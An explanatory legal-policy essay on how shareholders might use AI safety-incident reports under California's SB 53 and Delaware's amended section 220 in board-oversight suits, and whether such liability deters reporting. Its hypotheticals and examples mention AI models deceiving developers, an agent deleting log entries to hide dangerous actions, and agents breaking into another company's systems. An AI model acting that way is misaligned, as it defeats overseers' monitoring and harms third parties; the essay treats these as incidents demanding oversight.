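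When OES or California's Attorney General passes a report to other officials, it must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. Lawmakers may receive copies with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters. The exemption refers only to California's records law, so the federal Freedom of Information Act would govern a copy in a federal agency's files. The agency would probably refuse the shareholder's request under that act's exemption for confidential business information.

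The public will get only an annual summary. OES's first is due on January 1, 2027, under California's *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's first is due a year later. OES must anonymize and aggregate the information, so its summary might show four reported cases of deception without naming the developers. If the alarm incident happened in February 2027, it would probably not appear before January 2028, long after the accident.

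A summary that lists no incidents could still be useful. OES must review every incident report, so an empty summary would suggest that no developer had filed one. If a former employee had told a shareholder that a model deceived the company that year, the shareholder could then suspect that managers had hidden the incident. The inference would not be certain, because OES has to leave some sensitive information out of the summary.

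These exemptions restrict what officials give the public, but they do not stop a developer from handing over its own copy. Neither legislature made the report privileged, which would have protected it from disclosure in a lawsuit.

### Asking the company

Oversight suits typically follow a demand to inspect the company's books and records, according to Sidley's *Best Practices for Minute-Taking*. Delaware narrowed these demands in March 2025 with a bill, SB 21. Skadden, which often defends companies, explains in *New Day, New Rules* (2026) that the demands had often taken months to resolve, particularly when shareholders wanted emails and texts. Even under the old law, informal materials such as emails were "the exception and not the rule", according to Morris James (2026).

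The shareholder must now send a written demand under oath, in good faith and for a proper purpose. The demand must describe the purpose and the records with "reasonable particularity", and the records must be "specifically related" to the purpose. If the company refuses or does not answer within five business days, the shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order an inspection.

Investigating possible mismanagement is a proper purpose, but the shareholder needs a credible basis for suspecting it. A burst tank would be weak evidence by itself. A news story in which unnamed engineers said they had seen the same behavior in February would be much stronger.

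The Delaware Supreme Court considered that kind of evidence in March 2026, in a 3–2 decision in a case about the media company Paramount. According to McCarter & English's *A New Playbook for Books and Records Demands*, the court addressed when confidentially sourced press reports can support a demand, and when judges may consider events that happened after it. Barnard's *Delaware Supreme Court Signals Flexibility in Section 220 Actions* concludes that the decision gives shareholders some flexibility, particularly in fast-moving, high-profile situations. An AI accident could easily be one of these.

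Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) lists the nine categories of records that shareholders can now inspect. The important ones here are the minutes of board and committee meetings, records of any actions the directors took, and materials they received "in connection with actions taken". Questionnaires about the directors' independence could also help a shareholder argue that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue.

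The company can black out passages unrelated to the shareholder's purpose, as Zeberkiewicz and Mammarella (2025) explain. It can also make the shareholder agree to treat the records as part of any later complaint. The judge could then read the full minutes, including anything that helps the directors, rather than only the sentences the shareholder chose to quote.

### Would the incident report qualify?

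Whether the shareholder can get the report depends mostly on what the board did with it. The table applies the amended section 220 to four possibilities.

| What happened | Can the shareholder get the minutes? | Can the shareholder get the incident report? |
|---|---|---|
| The board received the report and voted on a response | Yes | Yes |
| The board received the report and did nothing | Yes | Uncertain |
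| The directors discussed the report, but nobody kept minutes | None exist, but a court can order a substitute | Perhaps, as part of the substitute |
| Managers never sent the report to the board | Yes, but they would not mention it | Only by showing a "compelling need" |

The amendment's wording could give a board that ignored a report's warning a better claim to keep the report secret than a board that responded. Suppose the March minutes record in one line that the directors noted the report. The company could argue that noting a report is not an action, so the directors did not receive it "in connection with actions taken". The shareholder could reply that a formal decision to note a report is an action. The shareholder's case would also be stronger if the directors had approved something related at the same meeting, such as the newer model's release.

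The one line in the minutes might be enough for a complaint anyway. It would show that the directors received the report, and SB 53 requires every such report to include the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. So the shareholder could describe much of the report without having seen it.

A shareholder who needs the report itself, or the emails about it, must show a compelling need and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the specific records are necessary and essential. Magistrate Christian Douglas Wright of the Court of Chancery was the first Delaware judge to interpret this language, according to A&O Shearman's *Court Of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220* (2026). In *Report Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Default Judgment*, Wright (2025) adopted a test under which the records must be pivotal to the shareholder's purpose and the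 information must not be available elsewhere.

An incident report fits this test fairly well. It would be central to an investigation of what the company knew, and the state's secrecy rules make it hard to get elsewhere. The shareholder can also identify the document precisely without having seen it, because SB 53 prescribes who files it, where and when. Proving that the report exists is harder, since the shareholder may have only a news story and a guess if the company has never admitted filing one.

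Wright's ruling also came in an unusually easy case. Unation, an events company, never sent a lawyer to court, so Wright accepted the allegations of its former chief executive, Robert Moran, as true. Moran had asked for 12 kinds of records. Wright held that seven were within the new categories and gave him nearly everything else as well. An AI developer would presumably send lawyers to oppose such a request.

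### When nobody kept minutes

If the board has no minutes of a meeting, the court can order the company to produce their "functional equivalent", but only as far as the shareholder's purpose requires. Wright defined a functional equivalent as a document or group of documents that contains substantially the same information and would lead a reasonable reader to substantially the same conclusions.

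Boeing's directors held a conference call after the first 737 MAX crash but kept no minutes. Management's notes for the call might count as a substitute for minutes today, although notes written beforehand show only what managers planned to tell the directors, not what the directors asked. If an AI company's board discussed an incident on a similar call, the shareholder could ask for the notes, the slides and perhaps an email summarizing the discussion.

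The court can order substitutes only if the minutes do not exist. A company with very short minutes could therefore refuse to produce the emails that would fill the gaps. This would not necessarily protect its directors. In *Marchand* and the 737 MAX case, judges inferred from what the records left out that the boards had done very little.

Judges may become more cautious about that inference. The 737 MAX shareholders had Dennis Muilenburg's emails to the board and Kenneth Duberstein's message about bad press, so their complaint described the directors' reactions fairly fully. Under the amended law, Boeing could have resisted producing many of those emails. If a company has produced only formal papers, its lawyers can argue that the directors' questions are in documents the law no longer requires it to produce.

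### The court challenge to SB 21

On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld Sections 1 and 3 of SB 21 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, but it did not rule on Section 2, which contains the new limits on inspection (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor*, 2026). Section 1 protects certain deals in which directors or controlling shareholders have a conflict of interest, and Section 3 sets out which past and future events the bill covers.

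According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of SB 21*, the court held in *Rutledge* that the law's protections for conflicted deals did not unlawfully take power from the Court of Chancery, and that the legislature could eliminate claims that had already arisen. Wright noted while the appeal was pending that nobody in it was challenging the changes to section 220. Those changes are in force, and although someone could still challenge them, there is little reason after *Rutledge* to expect a challenge to succeed.

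### Other ways to learn what happened

Instead of relying on section 220, a shareholder can get dates, internal events and admissions from government complaints such as California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI. In September, the Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System, a pension fund, sued Alphabet's directors over privacy violations. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Sued by Oklahoma Pension Over Privacy Breaches* (2026) reports that the fund cited a long history of regulatory actions as red flags.

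Companies also disclose a lot themselves. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in that staff had noticed warning signs in May and June. If the invented developer had mentioned the February deception in its annual report, the directors' signatures on that report would be evidence of what they knew, as in the AmerisourceBergen case.

Employees may know the most, but SB 53 protects them only when they report certain safety concerns to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. An engineer who gave the incident report to a shareholder's lawyer could not count on that protection.

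Shareholders could also get documents from securities class actions, in which investors sue over their own losses from misleading statements rather than on the company's behalf. Law360's *Alphabet Hit With Investor Suit Over Gemini Release Lag* describes a proposed class action alleging that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made a delayed AI model seem on track for a successful launch. A developer could face a similar suit if it told investors that its agents were under control shortly after reporting the opposite to OES. Any documents that became public in that suit would help a shareholder suing the directors.

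### Who can sue?

A shareholder needs only a small stake to bring most derivative suits in Delaware, but must have owned shares when the alleged wrongdoing happened. Someone who bought shares in the invented developer in July, after the accident, could not sue over the directors' inaction that spring.

This rule matters at Anthropic, which has only just acquired public shareholders. In its pricing announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it expected trading to begin on Nasdaq on November 19. The offering came to 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion at the offer price, according to its closing notice (Anthropic, 2026). Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that the company had set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary investors. Many thousands of people may now be able to demand Anthropic's records, but those who first bought shares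 in November cannot bring a derivative suit over earlier failures of oversight.

Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are all Delaware corporations. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, is incorporated in Texas. Since 2025, Texas has allowed public companies to block derivative suits by shareholders who hold less than a set percentage of the stock, up to a maximum of 3%. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake would be worth $30 billion, so very few shareholders could sue.

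OpenAI's shareholders include its nonprofit foundation and Microsoft. The foundation has little reason to sue, because nearly all its directors also serve on the company's board. Microsoft has a large business relationship with OpenAI to protect. A former employee with a few shares might be more likely to sue.

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This status does not let members of the public sue the directors. Shareholders can sue over how the directors struck the balance, but in a listed company those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million would buy about 24,100 shares. This minimum probably would not apply to a claim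 that directors ignored a red flag, because that is a different kind of claim.

The status could also help directors who respond to an incident. A board with a safety mission could more easily defend the cost of pausing a profitable model.

A founder with most of the votes cannot end a derivative suit by voting. The founder's control matters mainly when the judge asks whether the board could fairly decide whether to sue the founder. Directors who owe their seats to the founder may be reluctant to sue, but Delaware courts usually require more evidence than that, such as W.J. Rankin's ties to the Kruse family in *Marchand*.

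A shareholder would find it harder to argue at Anthropic that the directors were protecting the founders to keep their seats, because the founders do not choose most of the directors. A separate trust does, Fortune reported in October 2026, citing the company's filing to go public. The founders control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else.

### The first derivative suits over AI

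Shareholders have started suing directors over AI, but the early suits concern the data that companies used to train their models. Phil Rosen, an Alphabet shareholder, filed *Rosen v. Pichai* in federal court in California on November 11, 2026. The suit names 13 directors and officers, including Pichai and the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rosen v. Pichai* (2026). Rosen alleges that they adopted "an unlawful business strategy" of training models on pirated datasets and extracting voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded speech.

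The complaint uses the language of oversight claims. According to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, Rosen alleges that the board is ignoring red flags about unlawful training and that this has caused a "tidal wave of litigation" over copyright and biometric data. *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) adds that the suit links $169.6 billion of share buybacks to risks that investors allegedly never saw. A developer that bought back shares while keeping a serious incident secret might face a similar accusation.

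A shareholder has brought a similar suit against Apple's directors and executives, also in federal court in California. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* reports that the shareholder accuses them of knowingly using copyrighted works to develop the company's AI services. No court has ruled on the merits of either suit.

A shareholder suit over training data has two advantages over one about a safety incident. The shareholder can allege that the company broke copyright or privacy law, while a developer can have a terrible incident without violating SB 53. The warnings to directors are also easier to find, because authors and artists have been suing AI companies publicly for years. In the invented case, the shareholder would be trying to prove that directors ignored a document the public has never seen.

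Neither suit can produce the first Delaware ruling on AI oversight. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis wrote in May 2026 that no Delaware court had decided such a claim (*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). The federal judge in *Rosen* should apply Delaware law to the duties of Alphabet's directors, so a decision could still be useful elsewhere. The Apple case will be a weaker guide because Apple is a California corporation.

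### How long it can take to reach a trial

If the complaint survives the motion to dismiss, the limits on section 220 matter much less, because the shareholder can demand emails and question the directors under oath. Reaching trial can still take years. Meta shareholders first sued in 2018 over the company's handling of users' personal data, and in 2019 a judge ordered the company to let them inspect some of its records. The trial began on July 16, 2025, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

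Meta's shareholders also had a stronger legal basis than an incident report would usually provide, because they could accuse the directors of letting the company violate a specific legal order. The Federal Trade Commission had put Meta under a privacy order in 2012 and fined it $5 billion in 2019 for violating that order. The two sides settled on the second day of the trial, before Mark Zuckerberg testified, so the judge never decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

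## Would liability for ignored reports discourage reporting?

Liability for ignored reports would probably discourage some reporting, mostly before a company knows it has an incident to report. Staff who fear that a report will help shareholders sue can investigate less or decide that an event does not qualify. But once a company knows it has a reportable incident, its directors usually face more risk if they hide it than if they report it and respond.

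### How fear of a lawsuit could shape a report

Suppose an engineer notices gaps in a coding agent's activity logs, and finding the cause would take two people a week. If they find that the agent deleted entries to hide something dangerous, the company may have discovered a critical safety incident, which starts California's 15-day deadline for reporting it. If the engineer instead assumes a software fault and moves on, the company arguably hasn't discovered an incident.

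A committee analysis for the California State Assembly loosely described the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself. A law written that way would remove the advantage of not looking for incidents, but companies would break it whenever they honestly missed one. The reasonable-belief tests in New York and Illinois make it harder for a company to delay a report by waiting for a formal decision, but a company that never investigates may never collect the facts that would support such a belief.

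If the engineers do investigate, someone has to decide whether the deception showed "materially increased" catastrophic risk. A lawyer worried about a future lawsuit has a reason to answer no. If the answer has to be yes, the lawyer can still keep the report's description short and vague.

Liability could reduce what the board learns more than what the state learns. A red-flag claim depends on what directors knew, so a company could send OES a complete, timely report and protect its directors by never showing it to them. The directors would then not know to order a repair that the model needed, and OES, though well informed, cannot order one.

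Some incidents go unnoticed until someone looks. Matias and Zhang (2026) recount in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. According to GovAI, the public learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies' own announcements, companies that agents had attacked and government evaluators. Monitoring large numbers of agents is difficult, and many of the incidents may have fallen below the reporting threshold, so this doesn't show that fear of shareholders kept firms from finding or disclosing them.

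### Arlen on the value of not knowing

Jennifer Arlen, a law professor at New York University, has studied the same incentives in corporate crime. In *Evolution of Director Oversight Duties and Liability under Caremark*, Arlen (2023) argued against making directors strictly liable for any misconduct their company detects. Every discovery would then hurt them, however well they responded, so they would resist detecting misconduct, reporting it and cooperating with the authorities.

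Arlen did not think negligence would work either. If courts deferred to directors' business judgment, the rule would have no effect. If they did not defer, they would have to decide how much effort a company should put into preventing crime, which they lack the information to do. Arlen therefore supports the bad-faith standard that Delaware already uses.

Under that standard, directors who learn of a problem can avoid liability by making an honest effort to deal with it, so they have much less reason to fear the information. But directors who know nothing don't have to make that effort. Arlen pointed out that a company can profit from its directors' ignorance of misconduct, because knowledge would oblige them to stop it. *Caremark* as Allen wrote it left directors free to study policies and training programs while executives ran the investigations and sent them status reports.

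Arlen's remedy is a narrow duty to be informed. A board or one of its committees should hear about suspected misconduct the company has detected and weaknesses in the company's controls, wherever compliance is especially important to the company or to society. It should also oversee serious investigations directly. Arlen would judge importance to society by whether people could be hurt or killed, and whether the law regulates the risk closely or requires companies to report violations.

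Critical safety incidents fit this description fairly well, although Arlen was writing about crime, and developers may have to report incidents in which they broke no law. The argument about ignorance still applies. Weakening the oversight duty would not help a board that never sees the reports, while a specific duty to read them would remove the benefit of keeping them from the board.

### Sending the investigation through lawyers

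A company can also have a law firm investigate the gaps in the logs. Attorney-client privilege will usually let the company keep the firm's advice out of a lawsuit. This is proper, since the company needs frank advice on whether it has to report. It becomes a safety problem if engineers record their findings only in the lawyers' file, because the people who have to repair the model then learn less.

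Attorney-client privilege protects less than staff might assume. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that it covers communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so shareholders could still try to prove what the agent did and when engineers noticed. In 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court also let a Walmart shareholder see some privileged documents about alleged bribery in Mexico because the shareholder had shown good cause.

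Privilege can also hurt directors, as it did at AmerisourceBergen. A board that expects to rely on an investigation in court should have someone write a separate factual account that the company is willing to disclose.

### Why hiding an incident is usually the worse bet

The fines for failing to file are small for a large developer. Concealment is a greater risk to directors because it would weaken their defense if shareholders sued. Courts generally require a violation of law before they hold directors liable for poor oversight, according to the law article *Splitting Caremark's Atom*. If directors agree to hide a reportable incident, shareholders can cite that as the violation.

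Suppose that filing a report raises the chance of a $100 million settlement by one percentage point, because shareholders can cite the report later, and that hiding the incident raises the chance by ten points, but only if someone exposes the concealment. Filing then has an expected cost of $1 million to the directors and their insurers, and hiding has a higher expected cost if the chance of exposure is above 10%.

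Nobody knows the real figures, but if the comparison is roughly right, the chance that an engineer will speak up deters concealment more than a slightly larger fine would. SB 53 protects some of these people from retaliation, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that it does not protect outside firms hired to evaluate models. The calculation also does not apply to the company that never investigated the gaps in its logs, since it has no known incident to hide.

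The dismissed suit over the 2024 Boeing blowout is a good precedent for directors who receive reports and act on them. Zurn described a safety committee that met at least 23 times in about two and a half years. Its reporting system was meant to alert directors to significant safety incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as reasonably practicable. The shareholders filled 95 pages with routine reports and presentations, and Zurn warned that their theory could turn this reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty." Larkin and colleagues add that the board had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality and safety.

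The law firm Wachtell Lipton concluded on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that a documented, good-faith effort to run an oversight system "remains a bulwark against Caremark liability." Good records may also persuade a shareholder's lawyer who inspects them not to sue.

This case offers directors of AI companies only limited reassurance. Many of Boeing's reports had nothing to do with the cause of the blowout, but an AI incident report might describe the same behavior that later hurts someone. The directors would then need board minutes showing what they asked and why they chose their response.

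### Are directors more afraid than they need to be?

In *Oversizing Caremark*, Shiman (2025) examined every Delaware oversight case since the doctrine began. Shiman found that boards had changed how they work but courts rarely imposed liability, and concluded that the supposed revolution in directors' duties was "more rhetoric than reality."

Shiman's study criticized exaggerated accounts of the oversight duty and did not test whether liability discourages reporting. It still weakens the objection, because a director who knew how rarely these suits succeed would have little reason to suppress a report. But people act on the risk they perceive. If exaggerated fear has persuaded boards to set up compliance systems, it could also persuade their lawyers to limit what goes into them.

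*What Should Caremark Encompass?*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes much of the doctrine's force as "soft", working through norms and pressure from shareholders and others. If so, court results alone understate its influence. For incident reports, the norm matters more than the occasional verdict. If directors come to think that a serious board reads every incident report within days, managers will find it awkward to withhold one. But the doctrine will discourage reporting if lawyers teach that every report will become evidence in court.

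### Evidence from other reporting systems

It is too early to measure whether liability discourages reporting at AI companies, and a count of filed reports could not show how many incidents went unreported.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares incident reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries. Its framework covers seven features of these systems, including how authorities enforce reporting, whether reporters are anonymous and how close an event must come to causing harm. The case studies can help with designing a system, but they do not isolate the effect of directors' liability on the number of reports.

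Since 1976, pilots and others in aviation have been able to report unsafe events to NASA, which removes identifying details. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine the pilot or suspend their license, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A pilot who uses the system is confessing a personal mistake, whereas directors who read an incident report are more likely to worry about failing to act on it. The aviation example is therefore a better argument for protecting engineers than for protecting boards.

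Even in a protected system, the number of reports can be hard to interpret. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing created a confidential channel called Speak Up for employees to report safety concerns. In December 2023, a month before a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, managers told the safety committee that employees had submitted fewer reports than in 2022. The drop could have meant that there were fewer problems or that employees trusted the channel less.

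AI companies sometimes disclose incidents without knowing how the disclosure will affect them. Hoefer writes that Anthropic itself told the government about its model's visa applications and several other unintended actions. But Arnold and Llerena warn that when reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that don't. A general duty to report reduces that disadvantage because competitors have to file too.

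### What would reduce the problem, and at what cost

More confidentiality would help only a little, because California and New York already exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, and shareholders who want a report will usually look for the company's copy. It could also prevent useful warnings. Arnold and Llerena want officials to be able to warn other companies about weaknesses that an incident reveals, and a customer running the same model cannot protect itself from a danger it doesn't know about.

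Protecting companies that report promptly is more promising, provided the protection is narrow. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbors, rules that shield companies from some legal consequences when they report early and candidly. IAPS's earlier proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, would protect companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. It also suggests that developers joining a voluntary version pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith.

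California could waive its own penalties for an honest report that was late or incomplete. This would do little harm, though some companies might become careless about deadlines. It would be a mistake to shield directors from liability when they read a report and then ignore it, because that would remove their reason to act. California would also struggle to grant that protection, since Delaware law governs the duties of directors of Delaware corporations.

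A simpler trigger would probably help more than either change. To report deception under the current laws, a developer has to conclude that its model showed materially increased catastrophic risk, and a cautious lawyer will hesitate to put that in writing. If the law instead covered any escape from a test environment, the developer would only have to report that an escape had happened. Arnold and Llerena would include loss of control and model theft even when nobody is hurt. They also suggest that the developer could send a simple notice first and a fuller account later if a quick report would interfere with fixing the problem.

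A broader trigger would bring in many more reports, most of them minor. Each would be a weaker red flag than a report is now, so companies should be less afraid to file, but directors could also be less likely to notice the important ones. Officials would have the same difficulty. In the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study of SB 53, Scott Singer and colleagues list how officials sort incident information by urgency among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They want enough information about serious incidents to reach the government, because SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for later policy. Widening the trigger without paying for people to sort the reports could make that evidence harder to gather.

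None of these changes would make a company investigate the gaps in its logs. The state would need to set minimum standards for monitoring and investigation to do that. GovAI recommends specifying what data developers must preserve, which would at least let someone investigate later. Storing the records costs money, and shareholders might eventually use them in court.

Developers could also test whether their staff notice incidents. Boeing left debris in some of its planes to see whether inspectors would find it. An AI company could plant a falsified log and time how long its monitors took to notice it. If they never noticed it, the directors would have another warning to act on.
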